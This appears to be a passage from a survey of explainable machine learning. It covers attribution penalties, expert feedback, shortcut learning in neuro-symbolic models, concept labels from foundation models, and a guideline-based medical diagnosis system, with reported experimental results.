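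### Feedback in rounds

Marking every training example in advance takes a lot of an expert's time, and the expert may spend much of it guarding against mistakes the network would never make. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) therefore let the expert respond to the network's explanations. In each round, the program selects an example and shows the expert the predicted label and an explanation. The expert corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks the irrelevant part, and the program retrains the network with this correction.

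The program can use a correction to add counterexamples, which are copies of the picture with the same label but with the irrelevant part randomised, or to apply the penalty from Ross and colleagues. Schramowski and colleagues apply this penalty to the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns. Without corrections, a network trained on pictures of clothing with misleading corner patches was 48% accurate on test pictures with random patches. Accuracy rose to 82% with one counterexample per training picture, and to 85% with either three counterexamples or the penalty.

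The main experiment used images of small discs of sugar beet leaf lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. The researchers had infected some of the plants with a fungus. A network trained on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, distinguished infected from healthy samples with 99% accuracy. Its heatmaps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently in the two groups. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for relying on anything outside the leaf.

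Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%, as one would expect when a network loses a useful cue. To find out whether the network had really stopped using the agar, Schramowski and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with a uniform value. These are the resulting percentages of correct answers, with both groups counting equally:

| Background in the test images | Without correction | With correction |
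|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99 | 95 |
| Average of the background areas | 81 | 87 |
| Average of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

In the last case, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one remained fairly accurate. Its accuracy still fell by 8 to 13 points, so it may have relied partly on the background, although the artificial images could also have confused it in other ways. With ordinary colour images, no setting of the penalty made the network fully ignore the background, perhaps because these images contain less information about the disease in the leaf itself.

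The biologist's feedback in this experiment was one general decision about the background, so it is weak evidence of how many rounds an expert would need when mistakes differ from picture to picture. The researchers call that an open problem. They also used the penalty on the horse photographs with the source tag in the corner. The corrected network's heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, but its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Those test pictures still had the tag, so we can't tell from the drop whether the network got better or worse at recognising horses.

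### Corrections in terms of concepts

Marking a region does not help if the misleading cue is in the same place as the right evidence. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates this with computer-generated scenes. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In all training scenes of this class, the large cube is grey, but in the test scenes its colour is random. A heatmap that highlights the cube cannot show whether the network is responding to the cube's shape or colour, and an expert cannot tell the network to ignore the colour by marking the cube as relevant.

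Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary image network with a two-stage model. The model's concept extractor lists each object's shape, size, material, colour and position, and its inference layer computes the class from that list. They corrected the image network by pulling its heatmaps towards the relevant objects, and the two-stage model by pulling the attributions of its concepts towards the true class rules. These are the percentages of correct answers on test scenes without the misleading cues:

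| Model | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Image network, corrected heatmaps | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Two-stage model | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Two-stage model, corrected concepts | 91.3 | 95.0 |

With three classes, correcting the heatmaps barely helped, even though the heatmaps afterwards clearly highlighted the right objects. With seven classes, it helped about as much as correcting the concepts did.

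The feedback gave the two-stage model a considerable advantage, because the researchers supplied the true class rules for the training scenes. Anyone who can state those rules could instead write them as a fixed inference layer. The researchers had also pretrained the concept extractor on labelled scenes, so its concepts were nearly correct from the start. The experiment therefore tests whether attributions can repair the use of concepts, which SHAP-Backprop leaves to the inference layer's ordinary loss, but not whether they can repair grounding.

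An expert could more realistically give a general rule such as "never use the colour grey", because this requires knowing only what is irrelevant. This single rule raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The three classes are weighted equally, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 percentage points on average, apparently because the rule introduced new faults.

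*Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human expert with a second model, the critic. An explanation counts as good if it helps the critic do the task, and the first model then trains on both the task and the critic's feedback. The researchers report that this reduced the influence of misleading cues. But an explanation that an expert would reject can still help the critic. For example, if every large cube in the critic's data is grey, the explanation "grey" is very useful for identifying large cubes.

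### More selective penalties

Recent methods try to depend less on the quality of an expert's marks. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, give theoretical and experimental evidence that poor marks can make a network less accurate than no marks. They instead train a second network to produce the marks, and this method did better than six others on two collections that test a classifier on images from new sources. The second network learns the marks from the labels, however, so they contain no expert knowledge. The method is therefore more a way to improve accuracy on new images than a way to follow an expert.

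Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, keep the expert's marks but apply the penalty selectively. They divide an image into regions and look for a small set *S* that supports the prediction. The score of a set is

*F*(*S*) = *p*(correct class, given only *S*) + 1 − *p*(correct class, given everything except *S*)

A region scores highly if the network can recognise the object from that region alone and fails when the region is covered. If the highest-ranked region lies outside the expert's box, a penalty lowers its score. A second penalty applies to each lower-ranked region outside the box, but only to the extent that it adds support the higher-ranked regions did not supply. The penalties therefore do not apply to background that adds no support, whereas many earlier methods push all background attributions towards zero.

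This attribution comes from hiding parts of the image, so it is closer to the network's behaviour than a gradient is. Chen and colleagues report better accuracy and more overlap with the marks. Their comparisons include networks that received the same marks without an attribution penalty, which matters because the marks alone can help. They also checked most of the results with attribution methods not used in training. But they treat the marks as incomplete guidance and do not claim that the overlap proves the network relies on the marked regions.

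*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) drops the penalty and instead uses attributions to find image regions whose removal would push the prediction towards another class, then builds new training images from those regions. One reason it gives for dropping the penalty is that gradients may not fully capture how a network produces its predictions.

### When only the explanation changes

Training can make a network's attributions agree with an expert while its decisions continue to depend on the same cue.

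The digits with grey squares show how this could happen. In training, the square has a shade of 230 for the digit 1 and 205 for the digit 2. A network could respond identically to all shades between 218 and 242, and differently to shades just below 218. Its gradient with respect to the shade would then be zero at 230 and 205, so the penalty from Ross and colleagues would also be zero, although the shade would still determine the answer. The loss alone did not rule this out, but the networks in that experiment evidently did not learn it, since they were accurate when the squares had random shades.

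Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, looked for the problem in chest X-rays. In the first task, recognising an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital and 10% from another. In the second, recognising pneumonia, 90% of the sick patients were X-rayed from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. Both relations were reversed in the test data, so a network that relied on the hospital or the direction would do badly.

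The researchers compared several ways of directing a network towards the relevant region, and trained a network ten times with each. GradMask is a gradient penalty similar to that of Ross and colleagues. "Shuffled surroundings" means training on images with scrambled pixels outside the region, and "matched activity" means penalising differences between the network's internal values for the scrambled and original images. AUC is the chance that the network gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap measures how well the gradient heatmap matches the relevant region, from 0 to 1.

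| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matched activity | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, the networks trained with GradMask had the best heatmaps but did no better than guessing. The most accurate networks had slightly worse heatmaps than ordinarily trained ones. On the heart task, the networks with the highest average AUC had less heatmap overlap than ordinarily trained ones. Better heatmaps did accompany better test results on artificial pictures, where the cue was a small box well away from the relevant shapes.

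Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn patterns inside the relevant region and then respond to similar patterns outside it. They also suggest that some misleading cues lie inside the region. The heatmaps may also fail to reflect what the networks use. In either case, a good heatmap is poor evidence that a correction has worked. The samples were small and the reversal between training and test data was extreme, so the researchers are cautious about extending the result to other settings.

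If a penalty corrects a network's explanations without changing how it classifies, those explanations could do more harm than ones that show the rule it actually uses. Schramowski and colleagues asked 106 people to watch a simulated program learn to classify small pictures. When the program's explanations came to show a wrong rule, people trusted it less, even though all its answers were by then correct. Their distrust was justified, and a penalty that improved only the explanations would have removed the evidence that prompted it.

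### Testing without the misleading cue

The best reply to this objection is to judge a correction by the network's answers on data where the misleading cue is absent or random. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this systematically in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and made one of three cues predict the right answer in training: a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the main test, the cues were random.

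A simpler way to use the same marks is to train the network additionally on images that show only the clothing. In one comparison, these extra images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Attribution penalties shifted the attributions towards the clothing by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The extra images helped most against patches and strongly predictive backgrounds. They helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothing, and the attribution penalties were more competitive there.

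Even these modest gains may be overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty strength for each method that gave the highest accuracy on the images with random cues. A developer who does not know the cue has no such images, and would need something like the rule of thumb from Ross and colleagues to choose the strength.

Accuracy on ordinary test images often fell as accuracy on images with random cues rose. The researchers do not count this as a failure, since using the cue improves accuracy on ordinary images. But a penalty can also suppress legitimate evidence. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) finds such methods helpful but says they need a better balance between removing misleading cues and preserving the information that determines the label. Images without the cue help to show whether a network has lost only the cue or legitimate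 evidence too, because losing legitimate evidence also lowers accuracy on these images.

SHAP-Backprop has not had a test of this kind. Its training and test photographs come from the same collection, so any misleading relations in that collection would appear in both. The SHAP GED score cannot replace such a test, because it depends on the same type of attribution and the same graph as the penalty. A suitable test set might contain Renaissance facades in which the detector reports no trefoil arches, and facades in styles other than Renaissance and Gothic that have such arches. If the penalty had worked, the network would classify the first group as Renaissance but not the second.

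Someone must identify the cue before running such a test. Dembinsky and colleagues knew their cues because they had planted them. In the sugar beet study, the researchers could replace the agar in the test images only after the network's heatmaps had alerted them to it. Attributions can therefore help to find a misleading cue even where they are poor evidence that training has stopped the network from using it.

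## Training with concept labels, added tasks and narrower models

Attribution penalties need an expert who objects to particular reasons. Other remedies target what the concepts mean. They change the training so that a network that learns the wrong meanings no longer reaches the lowest loss, or so that it cannot learn those meanings.

A wrong reading of the concepts survives training if it gives the right label for every combination in the data, nothing else in the loss penalises it, and the extractor can learn it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* concludes that developers can change four things: the rules, the training data, the loss and the extractor's architecture. In the driving task, where a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, 27 readings fit the labels even when the data contain every combination, so developers have to change the rules, the loss or the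 architecture.

### From 27 readings to one

Concept labels change the loss. Suppose annotators label the concepts in the photographs that show a pedestrian but no red light. The extractor must now read this situation correctly, while each of the other two hazard situations still has three possible readings, which leaves 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of readings. The extractor can no longer swap pedestrians and red lights, but it may still report a pedestrian when it sees only a red light. Labels for a second hazard situation reduce the total to three, and labels for the third reduce it to one. The clear road needs no concept labels, because the rule already fixes its reading.

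Marconato and colleagues warn that ruling out every shortcut this way can require labels for all combinations of concepts, and their number doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. This worst case assumes an extractor that can learn anything. A real network that has learned to recognise pedestrians at green lights will probably recognise them at red lights too.

Developers can also train the extractor on a second task. For example, an ambulance in an emergency must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, so its label depends on pedestrians alone. A photograph with only a red light now means "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance, and only the correct reading gives both answers. A pedestrian means "stop" in both tasks, with or without a red light, so the extractor can still confuse those two situations. This leaves 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 of the 27 readings, all of which identify pedestrians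 correctly. A third task that depends on red lights alone, such as predicting whether a red-light camera would photograph a car that didn't stop, leaves only the correct reading.

The labels of these two tasks are really concept labels, so they save work only if someone has already recorded them for another purpose.

### Choosing tasks and rules

Adding other tasks helps less. With the training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 readings of the four digits give the correct sums. If the network must also output whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 readings remain. If it must output the product instead of the comparison, 4 remain. Marconato and colleagues write that sums and products together leave only the correct reading, but this is not true for these two pairs alone, because an extractor that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Requiring all three tasks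 leaves only the correct reading.

Nobody has a general method for designing such tasks, but developers can compare candidate tasks before training by using a program in the rsbench collection that estimates how many shortcuts each one allows.

Stricter rules need no extra labels. In the driving task with green lights as a third concept, an engineer could add the rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights would break this rule whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. If the data contain the six combinations that the rule permits, adding it reduces the number of readings from 5,184 to 1,024. Some of the remaining readings swap the two hazards only when no green light is visible, and a network is less likely to learn these than a plain swap.

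This remedy depends on knowing a true rule that separates the confused concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that addition has no such rule, because any further constraint would change what addition means. Their overview lists no experiments with stricter rules.

The same remedies are less effective if the inference layer is learned. Labelling the scenes that contain only a pedestrian reduces the 216 combinations of reading and layer to 54. Even if every concept is recognised correctly, the model can learn the wrong layer when the data have gaps. If no training photograph shows a pedestrian at a red light, the layer can learn to stop for exactly one hazard and drive on when there are two.

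### When only the correct reading is left

Training can miss the correct concepts even when every shortcut has been removed, as an experiment with handwritten digits shows. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) started from the rsbench task with digits from 0 to 4. Its four sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4) allow two wrong readings of 2, 3 and 4. Takemura and Inoue then added as many as three more sums.

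Their own method writes the rules as a matrix. Each column stands for a statement, such as "the pictures show a 2 and a 3", or for its negation, so a broken rule produces a correction for the responsible outputs. They compared it with several other systems, including NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training. One version of NeurASP had a list of the permitted digit pairs and the other had the rule of addition. These are the percentages of digits that each system read correctly:

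| Training sums | Matrix method | NeurASP, listed pairs | NeurASP, addition rule | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 19.1 |
| With 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 19.1 |
| With 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 19.1 |
| With 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 19.1 |
| With all three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 19.1 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test digits. In the first row, the matrix method and NeurASP therefore seem to have learned those two digits and misread the rest, as expected from the shortcuts.

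The second row is harder to explain by shortcuts, because only the correct reading fits all five sums. The sum 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the reading of 2, then 2 + 3 = 5 fixes 3 and 2 + 4 = 6 fixes 4. Yet the matrix method reached only 68.3% and one version of NeurASP only 41.1%, so these systems failed to find the correct reading, at least in the five passes through the data that the researchers allowed. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in every row. Something other than a shortcut must have caused this, because 0 + 0 = 0 forces a network to read zeros correctly.

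Takemura and Inoue credit the better results to the one-to-one match between network outputs and logical statements. Their other main experiment gives this idea only mixed support. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated picture as a 9. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the 6s, but NeurASP, which also has the one-to-one match, recognised none. DeepStochLog, a probabilistic system without the match, recognised 97.7%. On a second collection of digits, the figures were 42.4% for the matrix method and 56.6% for DeepStochLog.

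### Keeping different things apart

Reconstruction needs no concept labels. Developers add a second network, the decoder, to redraw the input from the concept values, and they penalise inaccurate copies. If the extractor outputs "red light" for every hazard, the decoder has no way to determine whether to draw a light or a pedestrian. The three hazard situations must therefore have three different readings, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign them. These six include the swap, because a decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the value named "red light" is on. Reconstruction reduces the 60 readings of the two digit sums to 36.

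If an extractor always gives different situations different readings, a developer can correct its remaining errors by renaming the readings, using a few labelled photographs to find which reading belongs to which situation. Renaming cannot repair an extractor that gives two different situations the same reading.

The decoder makes the model larger and harder to train. It also needs concepts that correspond to separate, visible parts of the image. Digits meet this requirement, but redrawing a pedestrian from a dashcam image requires first isolating the pedestrian from the street.

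Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. Developers make altered copies of each image, for example by shifting it slightly, and train the extractor to assign the same concepts to every copy and different concepts to other images. The alterations must not change the meaning, as rotating a 6 into a 9 would. An entropy term is even easier to use. It rewards the extractor for using all concept combinations about equally often across a batch of images, which discourages it from reporting the same hazard every time. But the term can't rule out the swap, which uses the combinations as evenly as the correct reading does. If some combinations are rare, the term also pushes the extractor towards reporting them too often.

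Neither method has been proven to reduce the number of shortcuts. Smoothing, which keeps the extractor from becoming certain, provably lowers the shortcut risk but leaves some shortcuts in place. For example, when the input shows only a pedestrian, the extractor can give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each, and the probability of "stop" is still 1. Smoothing also conflicts with concept labels and reconstruction, which both reward definite values.

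### A few examples, or one object at a time

Prototypes reduce the number of concept labels needed. In a method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia that Marconato and colleagues describe, annotators label a few examples of each concept. Each concept's prototype is the average of the network's internal values for its examples, and the extractor assigns concepts to a new image according to the image's distance from the prototypes. If images of the same concept form separate clusters inside the network, the method provably reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labelling does. This condition is hard to meet because a network that confuses two concepts may not form separate clusters for them.

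If the extractor reads each object separately, the network cannot attribute a cube's colour to the cylinder beside it. It can still misread every object of one kind in the same way, as in the XOR task. For street scenes, developers need boxes around the objects, either drawn by people or supplied by a detector that makes mistakes.

Marconato and colleagues list the benchmarks on which each remedy removed all shortcuts. A dash means that they list no test:

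| Remedy | Extra labels | Digit sums | Coloured shapes | 3D scenes | Dashcam images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Prototypes | yes, few | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Several tasks | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Reconstruction | no | yes | – | – | – |
| Abductive learning | no | yes | – | – | no |
| Entropy term | no | – | – | – | no |
| Objects read separately | no | – | no | – | – |

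The "yes" for reconstruction in the digit column cannot hold for every task the column covers, since 36 readings remain in the two-sum example. The last column, on real dashcam images, matters more for practice. None of the four remedies tested there removed all the shortcuts, not even concept labels.

### Labels from experts and from other models

The art experts behind MonuMAI drew thousands of boxes, which few projects can do. Many developers now get concept labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these labels replace human ones.

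The experiments used three image collections that already had concept labels: computer-generated 3D shapes with 42 concepts, celebrity faces with 39, and birds with 112. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object, identify the celebrity's gender and identify the bird's species. Every annotating model received the same list of concepts. This matters because language models that write their own lists sometimes include things no photograph can show, such as "a loud, melodious song" for a bird.

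The quality of the labels varied widely. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of reported concepts that were really present, and the second is recall, the share of present concepts that the model reported. Both are averages in per cent:

| Annotating model | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
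| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The annotator models did worst on the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suspect that artificial scenes differ too much from the models' training images, since those images must have included colours and shapes. The annotators were small and chosen partly for their low cost, and stronger models may do better.

The researchers then compared concept bottleneck models trained on the collections' own labels with models trained on labels from CLIP or Grounding DINO. Label F1 measures the final answers, and the concept score measures the predicted concepts; 1 is the best value for both. Leakage runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

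| Data | Source of concept labels | Label F1 | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | Original | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 3D shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 3D shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | Original | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Original | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
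| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On faces, both models with machine-made labels gave better final answers than the one with human labels, though their concepts were much worse. Anyone who compared only the final answers would choose the wrong model to learn from. The concept score is nominally an AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, so averages as low as 0.24 are strange. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

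### Why these remedies do not stop leakage

The models trained on the original labels also leaked, with scores from 0.10 to 0.41. Debole and colleagues measured leakage by training simple classifiers on the concepts least related to the label, once with predicted values and once with true ones. If the classifiers do better with the predicted values, those values carry extra information. The low scores for birds are only weak evidence that the concepts don't leak, because the true values predict the species so well that the predicted values can hardly improve on them, and because inaccurate models tend to score low anyway.

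A model trained with concept labels can still use different values, such as 0.9 and 0.7, as a code within the same kind of arch. Counting the readings also does not detect such codes, because it treats every value as 0 or 1.

Some remedies may make leakage worse. Reconstruction trains the extractor to pack as much information as possible into the concept values, including the colour of the stone. Contrastive learning pushes the values for two different facades apart even if both have the same elements. Adding a task gives a learned inference layer another label to predict, and hidden information could help it do so.

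Reading objects separately keeps the rest of the image out of each concept value, but it would not remove a code based on the arch itself. Fixed rules also help, because they cannot learn to treat 0.9 and 0.7 as different styles. For a learned layer, rounding the concept values is the more direct remedy.

### Explanations written from a clinical guideline

Doctors have written down not only the typical features of a disease but also some of their reasoning about them. BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast images, describes what each finding implies and how to grade the risk. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses these guidelines in a system called MedCBR.

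The method uses the guideline twice. Before training, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, writes a report on each image from the labelled concepts and the guideline. During training, an image network learns to match each image to its report and to predict the concepts and the diagnosis. After training, a language model writes an explanation from the predicted diagnosis, the predicted concepts and the guideline.

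Human labels are still essential. When the researchers gave the vision-language model only the image, its reports read well but were often wrong. Adding the guideline improved the reports' structure but did not fully correct the errors, so they also gave the model the true concepts and had a radiologist check every report. A radiologist had also labelled fifteen concepts for the main collection of 1,875 ultrasound images.

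MedCBR is not a concept bottleneck. It computes the diagnosis from the image network's internal values, and the concepts are a separate output of the same network. Harmanani and colleagues chose this design because concept labels are often incomplete and a radiologist's judgement may rest on cues that no listed concept covers. They also built versions with a true bottleneck, which shows what the choice gains. The medical figures are AUC in per cent, and those for birds are percentages of correct answers:

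| Version | Ultrasound | Mammography | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 93.5 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Bottleneck | 91.8 | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| Bottleneck, guideline reports | 92.0 | 83.1 | 72.9 |
| Separate outputs | 93.6 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| Separate outputs, guideline reports (MedCBR) | 94.2 | 84.0 | 86.1 |

The reports improved both designs. On the medical images, restoring the bottleneck lowers performance by 0.9 to 2.2 points, which seems a modest loss in exchange for a diagnosis that depends on the concepts.

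Without the bottleneck, the written explanation need not describe how the system reached its diagnosis. The language model is prompted to assume that the diagnosis is correct and to explain what the concepts imply. If the image network recognised a tumour by the scanner that took the picture, the explanation would still discuss the tumour's margins and shape. The language model can reject a prediction that doesn't match the concepts, but it can only find conflicts between the outputs it receives. In one bird example, it rejected the predicted species because too many concepts contradicted the field guide.

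The researchers' own comparison shows that a model can apply the guideline correctly and still miss most cancers. A radiologist graded explanations of 20 cases for how well they interpreted and combined the concepts. MedGemma, a general medical model that received the image and the guideline, scored 100% on both for ultrasound but detected only 35% of the cancers. The findings to which it applied the guideline often did not match the image. MedCBR scored 95.4% and 98.3% and detected 82.5% of the cancers.

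### Models that show which concepts are uncertain

Developers who lack enough labels or tasks can still build a model that shows which concepts its training left undetermined. Marconato and colleagues call a model aware of its shortcuts if it is confident about the concepts on which all interpretations that training has not ruled out agree, and uncertain about the others. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors are usually confident about both kinds of concept.

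In the driving task, such a model could average all 27 readings. On a clear road, every reading has neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so both concepts would get a probability of 0. In any hazard scene, two of the three possible readings include a pedestrian and two include a red light, so each concept would get 2/3, whichever hazard is present. The model would still give stopping a probability of 1, but the user would know from the 2/3 probabilities not to trust its reason for stopping.

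A single extractor that predicts each concept independently can't represent this kind of uncertainty. If it gives a pedestrian and a red light a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to a road with neither, and therefore to the answer "go". Training penalises that answer and pushes the extractor back towards certainty, whether or not its concepts are correct.

One solution, called bears, is an ensemble. Developers train several extractors with a loss term that favors different readings, then average their predictions. Every extractor gets the labels right, so the average does too, but its concept values become uncertain wherever the extractors disagree. Five to ten extractors were enough in the published experiments. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains one network that fills in the concept values step by step. After it sets the pedestrian value to absent, it can predict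 the red light with certainty. Marconato and colleagues report that its probabilities are at least as realistic as the ensemble's.

When annotators can provide only a few labels, they can label the concepts the model is least certain about, which in the driving task means hazard scenes rather than clear roads. In experiments with the bears method, this reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing examples by an ordinary predictor's uncertainty.

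An ensemble's confidence is harder to interpret. If a task has no shortcuts, all extractors that fit the labels perfectly must agree, but agreement does not prove that there are none, because the ensemble may have missed other interpretations of the concepts that also fit the labels.
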